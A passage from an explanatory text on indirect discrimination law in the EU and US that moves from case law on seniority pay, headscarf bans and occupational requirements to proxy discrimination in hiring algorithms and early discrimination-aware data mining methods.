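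The Court was much more lenient about seniority. It held that an employer need not specially justify rewarding length of service, because experience generally helps people do their jobs better. Two years later, in *Nimz*, it seemed less sure. The city of Hamburg defended slower promotion for part-timers by arguing that full-timers gain skills faster. The Court dismissed this as a generalisation and held that the value of experience depends on the work and on what an employee learns from a given number of hours.

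The case of Mrs Cadman, a manager at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gave the Court a chance to clarify this. In 2000/01 she earned £35,129, while four men in the same pay band earned between £39,125 and £44,183. The men had longer service, some of it in more junior posts. The British court that referred the case noted that women across the EU have shorter service than men, and that paying by length of service does much to keep women's pay below men's.

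In *B. F. Cadman v Health & Safety Executive* (2006), the European Court of Justice nevertheless kept most of *Danfoss*. An employer has to show that longer service means better work in a particular job only if the employee produces evidence capable of raising "serious doubts" about it. For example, Cadman might have done so by showing that inspectors learn little after their third year. This departs from *Bilka* because it excuses the employer from proving that a familiar enough criterion is appropriate. The rule is convenient for employers, but it protects one of the most common causes of unequal pay from close examination.

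### Market forces and broad statistics

In 1986, Pamela Enderby, a senior speech therapist in the British health service, earned £10,106 a year, while a principal pharmacist earned £14,106. Speech therapists were almost all women, and most pharmacists at the senior level were men. The health authority defended the difference by arguing that the two professions had negotiated their pay separately, without discrimination in either negotiation, and that pharmacists were in short supply.

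In *Enderby v Frenchay Health Authority* (1993), the Court assumed that the jobs were of equal value. It rejected the first defence, that pay had been negotiated separately, because an employer could then avoid the equal pay rule simply by bargaining with each profession separately. The Court accepted that a shortage of candidates can justify higher pay, but only as far as the shortage explains the difference. If the authority had needed to offer £1,000 of a £4,000 gap to recruit pharmacists, the other £3,000 would still need a justification. Where a court cannot work out the exact share, it must judge whether market forces mattered enough to justify some or all of the difference. The American cases on hiring tests have no equivalent partial justification, since an employer either may use a test or may not.

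*Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a law rather than an employer's policy. In 1985 the British government raised the period employees had to work before claiming unfair dismissal from one year to two. That year 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the new condition. The Court thought that these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women met it, but added that a smaller gap could also indicate discrimination if it persisted over a long period. The ratio of the two rates is 0.89, so the rule would also have passed the American four-fifths test.

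The government said that employers would hire more people if new recruits could not sue them. The Court accepted this aim and allowed member states broad discretion in social policy, but it held that "mere generalisations" about encouraging recruitment did not prove that the rule was a suitable way to achieve it. In 2000 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, decided that the gap was large enough to need a justification and that the government had provided one. It did not require proof that the rule had created jobs, so the warning about generalisations had little effect on the outcome.

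### The directives and the burden of proof

The first general European definition of indirect discrimination appeared in a 1997 directive on the burden of proof in sex discrimination cases. It covered neutral rules that disadvantage "a substantially higher proportion" of one sex, so proving discrimination almost always required statistics. Statistics on sex are easy to find, but many countries collect little or nothing on ethnic origin or sexual orientation. When the EU extended its law to these characteristics in 2000, it borrowed a different approach from its case law on migrant workers.

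Under the two directives of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs where "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people with a protected characteristic "at a particular disadvantage compared with other persons". The rule is still lawful if it has an objective justification, which means that it pursues a legitimate aim by "appropriate and necessary" means. Directive 2006/54, which now governs sex discrimination at work, has almost the same wording. The word "would" allows a claimant to challenge a rule that is likely to harm a group before anyone has counted those harmed. For example, a Sikh applicant can show without a survey that a ban on beards will exclude a larger share of Sikh men than of others.

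The 1997 directive also put the *Danfoss* approach to proof into legislation, and the later directives kept it. Someone outside the company can still struggle to establish the facts that shift the burden of proof to the employer. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice for a job with a German firm that rejected her both times without an interview, although she matched the advertisement. In 2012 the Court held that she had no right to learn whom the firm had hired or why, but that a national court could take into account the firm's refusal to disclose anything.

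The EU has since gone further with a directive on pay transparency, which member states had until June 2026 to implement. An employer that has breached its transparency duties must disprove pay discrimination even if the worker has not raised a presumption of it, unless the breach was minor and clearly unintentional.

### Legitimate aims, cost and profit

The directives do not list legitimate aims. Courts have accepted many, including rewarding experience, preventing fraud, encouraging employment and filling vacancies. The aim must be unrelated to discrimination, and Tobler notes that recent judgments also require a genuine need for the aim. According to Tobler, the Court of Justice readily accepts most aims, and employers are more likely to fail on proportionality.

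Saving money is an exception. The Court has repeatedly held that neither governments nor employers can justify discrimination solely because ending it would cost more. For governments, it reasoned that the right to equal treatment would otherwise vary with the state of the public finances. Another problem is that the saving can come directly from the discrimination it is supposed to justify. Jenkins's lawyers had argued in writing to the Court that, if commercial benefit were enough, an employer could pay women less "because they could be recruited for less pay than men".

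British courts turned this into the "costs plus" rule, under which an employer may rely on cost together with some other aim but not on cost alone. *Woodcock v Cumbria Primary Care Trust* (2012) shows how little the other aim may need to add. A health trust gave a redundant chief executive notice before consulting him, so that he would leave before his 50th birthday and not qualify for an early pension worth at least £500,000. This was direct age discrimination, which an employer can justify in much the same way as indirect discrimination. The Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal because the trust also genuinely aimed to end the employment of someone whose job no longer existed. In *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020), the same court accepted that a public body's need to live within its means is more than a wish to save money. The difference between the two is small, and a well-advised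 employer can usually satisfy the rule.

Profit raises the same problem. Companies do nearly everything to make money, and Bilka wanted to staff its shops on Saturdays because customers came then. European courts accept commercial aims of this kind. But if a company could name profit itself as its aim, the necessity test would rule out few practices, because hardly any fairer alternative would be exactly as profitable. If the aim is specific, such as covering Saturday shifts, the court can check whether a fairer alternative would also achieve it. The court can still consider cost at that stage, since an alternative that would ruin the employer is not realistic. Considering cost there seems better than including it in the aim, because the court then has to weigh the amount of money against the harm.

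### How strictly courts judge necessity

In *Hardys & Hansons v Lax* (2005), a brewery refused to let a manager share her job after maternity leave. The English Court of Appeal held that a tribunal must decide for itself whether the refusal was justified, and may not simply ask whether it was within the range of reasonable business decisions. The Court of Justice usually leaves this assessment to national courts, but it often gives them strong hints.

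Its hints were especially strong in *CHEZ* (2015). The case was about electricity rather than employment, but the directive on racial and ethnic origin uses the same test for both. In a mostly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, the supplier CHEZ had installed its meters on poles at a height of six or seven metres, where customers could not read them, compared with about 1.70 metres elsewhere. CHEZ said it was preventing tampering and theft, which it argued everyone knew were common in the district.

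The Court accepted the aim but not the appeal to common knowledge. It told the Bulgarian court to find out whether tampering was still a problem and whether other suppliers had managed with less drastic measures. Even if no other measure worked as well, the practice would be unlawful if its harm was out of proportion to the aim, and the Court clearly thought it was. The high meters stigmatised a whole district, including the many residents who had never stolen electricity. Weighing harm against benefit goes beyond the three parts of *Bilka*, and Tobler describes it as rare.

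The Court was far more accommodating to the employer in *Achbita* (2017). The security company G4S banned all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief, and dismissed Samira Achbita, a receptionist in Belgium, because she wanted to wear a headscarf. The Court treated the wish to appear neutral to customers as a legitimate aim and part of an employer's freedom to run a business. The ban was appropriate if G4S pursued neutrality consistently, and necessary if it covered only staff who dealt with customers. The Belgian court also had to consider whether G4S could have offered Achbita a job out of customers' sight without an extra burden.

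*WABE* (2021) tightened the test in two joined German cases, one involving a childcare company and the other a chain of chemist's shops. The Court held that an employer must prove a genuine need for neutrality, not merely a wish to look neutral, for example by showing that parents want carers who do not display their beliefs. The employer must also prove that it would suffer adverse consequences without the policy. The childcare company had at least applied its policy consistently, since it had also made an employee take off a necklace with a cross. The shops banned only large and conspicuous signs, which was inconsistent because a small sign also reveals a belief. The Court warned that such a ban could amount to direct discrimination.

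In *The Protected Grounds of Religion and Belief*, Van den Brink (2023) argues that the Court correctly classified these bans as indirect discrimination but demanded too little justification for them. In *Bougnaoui*, decided on the same day as *Achbita*, an employer could not rely on a customer's wishes to stop one employee from wearing a headscarf at that customer's premises. A company that banned every religious sign for every employee at all times had a better defence, although its rule harmed more people. Van den Brink contrasts such bans with a hospital's rule that staff keep their forearms bare. The hospital's rule also burdens some religious employees, but if it prevents infections, the hospital has a reason that does not depend on anyone's view of religion. The contrast is convincing because, although *WABE* requires more evidence than *Achbita* did, some of that evidence can consist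 of customers' discomfort with the employee's religion.

Public employers have even more room. In a 2023 case from the Belgian municipality of Ans, the Court allowed a public authority to ban visible signs of belief for all its staff, including those who never meet the public. The authority must apply the ban consistently and limit it to what is strictly necessary. The Court left member states and their public bodies free to choose this policy or another, such as allowing religious dress for everyone.

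The Court has become stricter on pay for part-timers. Brightmine's *Equal pay* summarises the Court's 1994 judgment in *Helmig*, which allowed employers to pay an overtime premium only for hours beyond the normal full-time week. The Court reasoned that part-timers received the same total pay as full-timers for the same number of hours. A woman with a 20-hour contract who worked 25 hours earned as much as a full-timer would for 25 hours, so the Court found no difference in treatment.

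In July 2024 the Court decided a case about two part-time carers at KfH, a German provider of kidney dialysis. KfH paid a 30% overtime supplement only for hours beyond a full-timer's normal hours, which were 38.5 a week. This time the Court compared the point at which each group began to earn the supplement. A full-timer earned it from the first extra hour, but a carer with a 20-hour contract would first have to work the equivalent of 18.5 extra hours a week at the ordinary rate.

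The rule's defenders said that it discouraged employers from ordering overtime and treated full-timers fairly. The Court rejected both arguments. Extra hours from part-timers were cheaper, so the rule encouraged KfH to ask them for more, and paying everyone a supplement for work beyond their own contracted hours would not disadvantage full-timers. KfH also pointed out that most of its full-timers were women. Women made up about 85% of its part-timers and 68% of its full-timers, so roughly 58% of the women and 35% of the men worked part-time. The Court held that the claimants did not have to show that most full-timers were men. In December 2024 the German Federal Labour Court awarded one of the carers the time supplement and €250 in compensation.

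The Court decided two disability cases in September 2025. In *Bervidi*, an Italian station worker had asked for fixed morning shifts so that she could look after her severely disabled son. The Court held that the ban on indirect discrimination also protects employees disadvantaged because they care for a disabled child. It also held that their employers must make reasonable adjustments unless the burden would be disproportionate. In *Pauni*, it allowed Italy to apply the same sick-leave limits to disabled and other workers, provided that the limits go no further than needed to ensure that staff are able and available to work, and do not hinder reasonable adjustments.

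### Essop: a disadvantage that nobody could explain

Officials at Britain's Home Office had to pass a Core Skills Assessment to qualify for promotion to certain grades. A 2010 report found that candidates from ethnic minorities passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and that those aged 35 or over passed at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. Chance could not plausibly explain gaps this large, but nobody could identify the cause. The Court of Appeal held that the claimants had to prove why the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had failed it for that reason.

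The UK Supreme Court reversed this decision in *Essop v Home Office* (2017). Britain was still in the EU, and its Equality Act defines indirect discrimination in much the same way as the directives. Lady Hale wrote that no version of the definition had ever required an explanation of why a rule disadvantages a group. Claimants must show that the rule causes the disadvantage, which they can do with statistics. They must also have suffered the disadvantage themselves. The Home Office could still defeat a claim by justifying the test or by showing that the candidate had failed it for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing or arriving late.

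A second claimant in the same judgment, a Muslim prison chaplain named Naeem, did know the reason for his disadvantage. The prison service paid chaplains partly by length of service, and until 2002 it had employed only Christian chaplains on salaries, so Muslim chaplains had not had time to reach the top of the scale. The Court of Appeal had ruled that the reason for the disadvantage had to relate to religion itself. The Supreme Court disagreed, but Naeem still lost because the service had justified the scale as part of a transition to a shorter one.

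Under *Essop*, claimants do not have to explain why a selection method disadvantages their group, which could have been impossible for complex or secret methods, including algorithms. An unexplained gap between groups can still be lawful, but an employer that does not know why its test produces one will probably struggle to show that the test is necessary.

### Europe and the United States compared

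The table compares the European test with the rules under Title VII.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Any legitimate aim for which there is a genuine need | The practice must be job related for the position |
| **Strictness** | Appropriate and necessary; occasionally the court also weighs harm against benefit | Consistent with business necessity, which some courts read as minimum qualifications and others more leniently |
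| **Burden** | The employer proves the whole justification | The employer proves business necessity, and the claimant proves that there is a better alternative |
| **Alternatives** | The employer must rule out less harmful means | The claimant must identify one that the employer refuses to adopt |

Formally, European law accepts more aims than US law but examines the means more strictly. An employer's wish for a neutral image has little to do with how well a receptionist does the job, so it would be harder to defend under the US test of business necessity. An American in Achbita's position would probably not need to claim disparate impact, because Title VII also requires employers to accommodate religious practice. Since *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), an employer can refuse only if the burden is substantial in the context of its business, and customers' hostility to religion does not count toward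 that burden.

The European test for age is much stricter than the American one. European law applies the same requirements of appropriateness and necessity to older workers as to other groups, whereas an American employer needs only a reasonable factor other than age. Both systems treat seniority pay favourably. Title VII protects genuine seniority systems unless the employer intends to discriminate, while under *Cadman* an employee can still raise serious doubts about such pay.

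American law requires more evidence to justify tests than EU law does. The EU has no counterpart to the Uniform Guidelines, and its courts have not developed detailed standards for validation. A European judge may accept a sensible explanation of why a criterion suits a job where an American court would expect a job analysis or a statistical study. Enforcement in the EU is also uneven. According to Tobler, the European Commission found that national courts had only a limited awareness of the concept of indirect discrimination and seldom applied it.

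The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose that women without a licence challenge the haulage firm in each system. Both courts accept that the firm needs competent lorry drivers and that the licence helps to identify them. The women suggest that the firm could train more than the ten recruits it already trains each year. The firm says it has no room for more, but neither side has figures on instructors, costs or how long training takes. The firm should lose in Europe, because it has not ruled out a less harmful way of finding drivers, but win in the US, because the women have not proved that their alternative would work.

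## Since 1977: when a protected characteristic may itself decide

Dianne Rawlinson's lawsuit ended Alabama's height and weight rule for prison guards, but a separate regulation still reserved "contact" posts in the state's maximum-security men's prisons for men. Guards in these posts worked at close quarters with prisoners. Because the regulation openly discriminated by sex, Alabama had to show that being male was a bona fide occupational qualification for the posts.

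Title VII accepts such a qualification only where it is "reasonably necessary to the normal operation of that particular business or enterprise". The exception never covers race, so an American theatre that wants a Black actor to play Martin Luther King would need another defence, such as freedom of speech.

### Prison guards and battery makers

In *Dothard* the Supreme Court called the exception extremely narrow but applied it to Alabama's prisons. According to the summary in U.S. Reports, violence there was "the order of the day". All the prisons were understaffed, inmates slept in dormitories, and the state mixed sex offenders at random with other inmates. The Court said that a woman can normally decide for herself whether a job is too dangerous. But it expected inmates in these prisons to attack female guards because they were women, which would stop the guards from keeping order, the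 main part of their job.

Justice Marshall argued in dissent that the state should respond to attacks on guards by punishing the prisoners responsible, not by excluding women. His view seems better, since much of the danger came from conditions that Alabama had created and that a federal court had already held unconstitutional.

The Court was much stricter with Johnson Controls, a battery maker. Lead is a main ingredient of batteries and can harm a fetus. At first the company only warned women of the risk, but in 1982 it barred them from jobs with high lead exposure unless they had medical proof of infertility. Between 1979 and 1983, eight employees had high levels of lead in their blood while pregnant, and one of their babies later had a raised level too. According to FindLaw's text of the 1991 judgment, the people who sued included a woman who had chosen to be sterilised to keep her job,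 a 50-year-old divorcee who had lost pay when the company transferred her, and a man who had been refused leave to lower his lead level before becoming a father.

The appeals court treated the policy as neutral, applied the business necessity test and found for the company. All nine justices of the Supreme Court disagreed. Because the policy named women, the company had to meet the stricter test for an occupational qualification, however good its motives were. Justice Blackmun, writing for five of them, held that the word "occupational" confines the exception to skills and aptitudes for the job, and fertile women made batteries as well as anyone else. The company also could not rely on the extra cost of employing them, although the Court left open whether it could do so if the cost threatened the company's survival.

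Justice White would have allowed employers to consider the cost of lawsuits by injured children. He pointed out that the danger in *Dothard* had come largely from inadequate staff and facilities, so the Court had already allowed one employer to avoid the expense of making a job safe for women. He was right that the two decisions are hard to reconcile, but this may be a better reason to doubt *Dothard* than to excuse Johnson Controls. White also recalled that the legislators of 1964 had given a female nurse for an elderly woman as an example of a permissible requirement. A male nurse could do the same work, so the example concerns the patient's privacy rather than the nurse's ability. The majority said that the Court had never decided whether privacy can justify such a requirement.

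### Firefighters, pilots and a customer's wishes

The European exception applies where a characteristic related to a protected ground is a "genuine and determining occupational requirement" because of the nature of the work or its context. The aim must be legitimate and the requirement proportionate. Computer scientists later used the phrase for almost any job-related reason behind a gap between groups, but in law the exception excuses only open differences in treatment. EU law allows member states to apply the exception to race, so a European theatre could openly look for a Black actor.

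Colin Wolf applied to join the fire service in Frankfurt, which turned him down because he would be over 30 when the next recruits started. In *Wolf* (2010), the Court of Justice accepted that the real requirement was exceptional fitness, and that few people over 45 are fit enough to fight fires. A recruit who joined before 30 could fight fires for at least 15 to 20 years after training, but one who joined at 40 could do so for ten at most. The Court let the fire service plan its workforce by averages and did not ask how fit Wolf himself was. This reliance on averages is hard to reconcile with a narrow exception. American law reaches a similar result through an exemption for state and local governments that hire firefighters and police.

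The Court was stricter a year later in *Prigge* (2011). Lufthansa's collective agreement ended pilots' contracts at 60, although international and German rules let them fly until 65 if they shared the cockpit with a younger colleague. The Court agreed that pilots need particular physical abilities and that safety is a legitimate aim, but it found no reason to think Lufthansa's pilots became unsafe five years earlier than other pilots. In 1985 the U.S. Supreme Court had upheld a similar verdict against Western Air Lines, which required its flight engineers to retire at 60.

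Lufthansa could not use the EU's separate and wider justification for age either. That provision covers social aims such as employment policy and vocational training, and the Court held that air safety is not one of them. Governments and employers have mainly used the provision to defend compulsory retirement, which they often present as a way of sharing jobs between generations. EU law gives employers no equivalent justification for treating people differently by sex, race or religion.

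The Court of Justice held in 2017 that an occupational requirement must follow objectively from the work or its context, and that an employer's wish to please a customer does not meet this test. The case concerned Asma Bougnaoui, an engineer at a French IT company. Van den Brink recounts that she had heard when she was appointed that her headscarf might cause difficulties with customers, but wore it there for almost a year and a half without problems. One customer then objected, and the company dismissed her when she would not agree to take it off for customers. A US appeals court had rejected a similar argument in 1971 from Pan American World Airways, which hired only women as flight attendants because passengers preferred them.

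### Sex as an input to a model

A hiring model that lowers an applicant's score because she is a woman discriminates openly. The employer has a defence only if the job requires a man, and very few jobs do. In the US it makes no difference that the model also weighs dozens of other facts, because an employment practice is unlawful if sex was "a motivating factor".

Accurate prediction is no defence here. Los Angeles once made its female employees pay more into their pension fund than men because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but in *Manhart* (1978) the Supreme Court held the practice unlawful, since many women die earlier than the average man. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar European case from outside employment, *Test-Achats*, in which the Court of Justice ruled against insurance premiums that differed by sex,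 although sex helps predict claims.

### When a proxy counts as the characteristic itself

Most developers therefore leave sex out of the model. In the US this usually avoids disparate treatment, unless somebody chose another input to exclude women. European law is stricter, because a criterion can be directly discriminatory without naming the characteristic, as the marriage condition for staff benefits was. In *Dekker* (1990) the Court of Justice held that an employer who refuses to hire a woman because she is pregnant discriminates directly on the basis of sex.

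Many lawyers treated biased algorithms as a problem of indirect discrimination. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that this view is too narrow because some biased algorithms discriminate directly. If they are right, some employers will lose the defence of objective justification, however useful their models are.

Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, describes two ways a model might discriminate directly. It might use an inherently discriminatory criterion, for example by scoring girls' schools lower than boys' schools. Or it might reproduce the unconscious bias of the managers whose past decisions it learned from. British courts treat a manager's unconscious bias as direct discrimination, and Kelly-Lyth sees no reason to treat it differently when a model has copied it.

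It is difficult to say how closely a criterion must match a protected characteristic to be inherently discriminatory. British courts look for an "exact correspondence", a test they trace to a case about a swimming pool in Eastleigh. The pool let people in free once they reached pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so men aged 60 to 64 paid and women of the same age did not. Under the test, everyone whom the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic, but not everyone with the characteristic has to be disadvantaged.

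The Court of Justice seems to accept less. In *WABE*, it warned about bans on large signs because some religions require large signs, such as headscarves, even though such a ban would also apply to someone wearing a large political badge. No European judgment has settled whether an overlap of 80% or 90% would be enough.

The British test also produces odd results when applied to models, because models reward some facts and penalise others. A penalty for having attended a girls' school harms only women. But *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Parviainen, 2024) cites an audit which found that a CV-screening tool favoured applicants called Jared and those who had played lacrosse at high school. Hardly any women are called Jared, but most men also miss the bonus for that name, so the correspondence between sex and disadvantage is not exact.

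Weerts and colleagues propose that a claimant should show that an input is inextricably linked to the protected characteristic (proxy capacity) and that it significantly influenced the person's result (proxy use). For example, a photograph may reveal an applicant's skin colour without that information affecting the model's output. Inputs that are harmless individually can also form a proxy together. If a school admitted only boys until a certain year, attendance there combined with an age above some limit identifies an applicant as a man.

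They try a search for such links on US census data from 1994, which computer scientists often use to test fairness methods. Their measure, mutual information, runs from 0 for unrelated variables to 1 for interchangeable ones. It is only 0.271 between sex and a person's relationship to the householder, but two of the possible relationships, "husband" and "wife", reveal sex almost perfectly. A developer who checked only the overall figure would miss them. The opposite mistake is to read too much into a strong link. Everyone in the data born in Laos belongs to one racial category, but there are only 23 of them, and the Court of Justice has refused to infer ethnic origin from country of birth.

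The licence in the haulage example is far from inextricably linked to sex. Forty of the women hold it and 40 of the men do not, so a preference for licence holders is indirect discrimination at most, and the firm can try to justify it. Sales jobs are harder to classify. Kelly-Lyth imagines a model that scores slow speakers higher because they sell more. If they sell more only because customers prefer men and men speak more slowly, the model is predicting whom customers will like. After *Bougnaoui*, an employer could not defend the customers' preference for men as an occupational requirement.

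Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, draw the line differently. They suggest that discrimination is direct when someone regards the characteristic as a factor in favour of treating a person badly. On this account, an employer that does not know its model penalises girls' schools would probably not discriminate directly. The European cases fit the broader view better, since the managers of the Eastleigh pool need not have thought about sex at all.

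Applicants still face a problem of proof under the broader view. Parviainen compares a screening tool whose rules an expert can read with one built on GPT-4, a large language model that may give different answers to the same CV. She argues that even if nobody can identify the proxy, an applicant might show in some other way that the protected characteristic determined the result. Employers that operate in both systems may not be able to rely on one design. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) warns that a model designed to comply with US law may breach UK law.

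### Different cut-offs for men and women

The same rules restrict employers that want to help a disadvantaged group. Suppose the haulage firm wants to hire equal numbers of men and women. It could select 60% of the women with a licence and 43% of the men with one, and change nothing else. Or it could drop its preference for licence holders and select 30% of all applicants.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Recruits without a licence |
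|---|---|---|---|
| Current preference for licence holders | 26 | 34 | 10 |
| Different rates for women and men with a licence | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| No preference for licence holders | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Different rates cost the firm nothing, while dropping the preference means training 20 more recruits. But with different rates, the firm treats two people with the same licence differently because of sex. Even if it replaced only one man with one woman, which would be enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule, it would be choosing her because of her sex.

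Section 703(l) of Title VII, added in 1991, explicitly bars employers from adjusting test scores, using different cut-offs, or otherwise altering test results on the basis of a protected characteristic. Congress was reacting to the US Employment Service's practice in the 1980s of ranking people who took its aptitude test only against others in their own racial group. As a result, a Black applicant ranked higher than a white applicant with the same raw score. The Supreme Court later relied on the section in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which limits an employer's freedom to discard a test because of its racial results.

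In 2016 an appeals court allowed an exception, although the wording seems to leave no room for any. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14. Jay Bauer, who did 29, sued. The court held that different numbers are lawful if they reflect physiological differences and require the same level of fitness from both sexes. This reasoning seems unlikely to extend to a model that scores CVs.

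American law has permitted some preferences. In 1987 the Supreme Court allowed a Californian county agency to promote a woman who had scored 73 in an interview over a man who had scored 75, under an affirmative action plan for jobs that no women held. The agency had counted sex as one factor and did not adjust the scores. Such plans have been less certain to survive since 2023, when the Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions.

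### Positive action in Europe

EU law allows, but does not require, member states to permit positive action, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. The Court of Justice has generally accepted outreach and training but has been strict about preferences in hiring.

In *Kalanke* (1995), a woman was chosen over an equally qualified man for a section manager job in Bremen because women were under-represented at that level. The Court rejected the rule behind the choice because it gave women "absolute and unconditional priority". Two years later, in *Marschall*, it approved a similar rule with a saving clause that allowed a man to be chosen for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it struck down a Swedish policy that let a university appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

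*The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) applies these cases to algorithms. A lower cut-off for women resembles the Swedish policy, because it can put a woman ahead of a man with a higher score. An employer might instead treat candidates whose scores lie within 0.05 of each other as equally qualified and then prefer the under-represented group. The employer would also need a saving clause, and a person who reviews individual cases instead of approving whatever the program proposes. Judges may find it hard to decide whether 0.90 and 0.92 are equal qualifications, since such scores are less certain than their decimals suggest.

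All this assumes that the scores measure qualifications properly. Suppose that the haulage firm's supervisors mark women five points lower than men for the same driving. If the firm adds five points to each woman's score, she gets the mark she should have had. Weerts and colleagues argue that such a correction prevents discrimination and is not positive action. They cite the dating app Breeze, which asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute replied that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to take measures.

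The argument is persuasive where there is good evidence of the error. But nobody can tell from the scores alone whether supervisors marked women down or the women had less practice driving lorries. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a program which simply equalises selection rates may overcorrect and become positive action. They prefer to change what the model predicts or to collect better data. For instance, the firm could replace its supervisors' marks with accident records.

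A model may also be less accurate for women because its training data included few of them. Developers can give women's records more weight in training, though this can distort the scores if the share of people who do the job well differs between the groups. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that American law may permit developers to use group membership in training as long as the finished model does not use it to score applicants. Adding five points to the women's scores is riskier in the US, because section 703(l) contains no exception for biased tests. An American employer that discovers such a bias would do better to replace the test.

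## 2008 to 2015: legal defences become formulas

The courts in *Griggs* and *Bilka* each examined one employer's rules, and only because somebody had sued. In *Discrimination aware data mining* (2008), Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, three computer scientists at the University of Pisa, proposed searching whole databases of past decisions for discrimination that nobody had noticed. They also showed that deleting race or sex from the data does not guarantee fair decisions, because other facts about a person can reveal them. Over the next few years they turned several legal concepts into calculations, including the employer's defence.

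### Searching for discriminatory rules

The Pisa software looks for patterns of the form "applicants with these characteristics get this decision". The confidence of a pattern is the share of such applicants who got the decision. In an invented example from Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, a lender gives a bad credit rating to 25% of applicants in New York City but to 75% of the Black applicants there, so adding race to the pattern triples its confidence. The authors call this ratio extended lift. For a protected group *A*, a context *B* (here, the city) and a decision *C*,

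elift = conf(*A*, *B* → *C*) / conf(*B* → *C*).

The program lists every pattern whose extended lift reaches a set threshold. Ruggieri and colleagues describe this threshold as the boundary between lawful and unlawful discrimination, but no statute sets one for extended lift, so the analyst has to choose it.

The result also depends on the choice of measure. The haulage firm rejects 74% of women and 70% of all applicants, which gives an extended lift of only 1.06, although the same decisions fail the four-fifths rule. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2013), in *The Discovery of Discrimination*, set out seven measures and accept that choosing one means choosing a moral standard. They associate the EU with ratios of rejection rates and the US with ratios of selection rates. But EU law prescribes no particular measure, so the division is less clear than they suggest. They also attribute the four-fifths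 rule to the US Equal Pay Act, but it comes from the Uniform Guidelines.

The paper tests the method on 1,000 customer records from a German bank. Female foreign workers who wanted a loan for a new car ranked near the top of the list. Of these 47 applicants, 13 (27.7%) had a bad rating, which the paper treats as a refusal, compared with 17.5% of everyone who wanted to buy a new car. An auditor who only compared men with women would not have looked at this group. But the group is small, and the program picked it out of a huge number of combinations because its rate was high. Some combination will nearly always look bad by chance, so a result like this is a reason to investigate but weak evidence of discrimination.

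Indirect discrimination is harder to find when the records omit race. The 2013 chapter takes an example from a British case about a Liverpool furniture shop and adds invented numbers. The shop turns away 9% of job applicants across the city but 99% of those from one postal area, where 80% of residents are Black. If 100 people from the area apply, 80 of them Black, the shop considers only one. Even if that person is Black, the shop turns away 79 of the 80 Black applicants (98.75%), about 11 times the city-wide rate. The calculation is useful in countries that collect little data on ethnic origin, though it assumes that applicants from the area have the same racial mix as its residents.

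### A defence under the wrong name

Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), in *Integrating induction and deduction for finding evidence of discrimination*, also modelled the arguments against an allegation. In the 2013 version, a company that rejects an unusually high share of women replies that it rejects people who cannot drive a truck. The authors call this reply a "genuine occupational requirement" and test it against the data in two steps:

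1. Nearly all of the women must lack the requirement, so conf(women → cannot drive a truck) must be close to 1.
2. The company must reject people who lack the requirement at least as often as it rejects women.

If both conditions hold, the pattern about women counts as an instance of the pattern about trucks. In a looser version, the analyst chooses a number *p*, such as 0.8. At least that share of the women must lack the requirement, and the rejection rate in the second step need only reach *p* times its original threshold.

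The haulage firm passes the second step, because it rejects 90% of people without a licence and 74% of women. It passes the first only if the analyst sets *p* at 0.6 or lower, because 60% of the women have no licence. Its reply fails at any higher *p*, even though the firm selects men and women with the same licence status at the same rate.

The first step seems to get the law backwards, since a requirement passes more easily the more women it excludes. The police force's height rule would pass more easily than a rule that excludes only half of the women. The paper adds that the requirement must be genuine for the job, but neither step tests this, even though Duke Power lost on that point.

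The name "genuine occupational requirement" is also wrong. An occupational requirement excuses only direct discrimination, but asking for truck drivers is a neutral rule, so the reply is closer to business necessity. The paper quotes the European test of objective justification correctly, then gives "genuine occupational requirement" as the typical example of it and "business necessity" as the American name for the same thing. A reader who took the label literally might conclude that a good statistical explanation can excuse direct discrimination. The two steps also leave out less discriminatory alternatives, so the company never has to explain why it could not train more people to drive.

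On the German data, these tests found some such explanation for the vast majority of the suspicious patterns. The paper concluded that prima facie evidence of discrimination is, "fortunately", extremely difficult to establish. This conclusion is too reassuring, because the bank recorded 20 facts about each customer, and with so many combinations a program will often find something that most members of a small group share. The tests also accepted any explanation that fitted, whether or not it was a good reason to refuse a loan.

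The 2013 chapter describes a second reply, based on graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university as a whole admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues (2015) write in *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination* that most departments slightly favoured women, but women tended to apply to the departments that rejected more people. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that the departmental figures are the right ones to use if departments made the decisions. Comparing people within groups in this way suits the haulage firm much better than the two-step test does, because the firm's rates are equal once applicants are sorted by licence.

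### Splitting a gap into explained and unexplained parts

In 2009 Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed changing some of the labels in training data so that a model would select men and women at the same rate, a criterion now called demographic parity. If part of the gap in selection rates has an acceptable cause, however, closing the whole gap puts the group with the higher rate at a disadvantage. In 2011 Indrė Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders therefore suggested measuring the acceptable part first and removing only the rest. Bonchi and colleagues describe this work as dealing with "genuine requirement", so the Pisa group's term was still in use.

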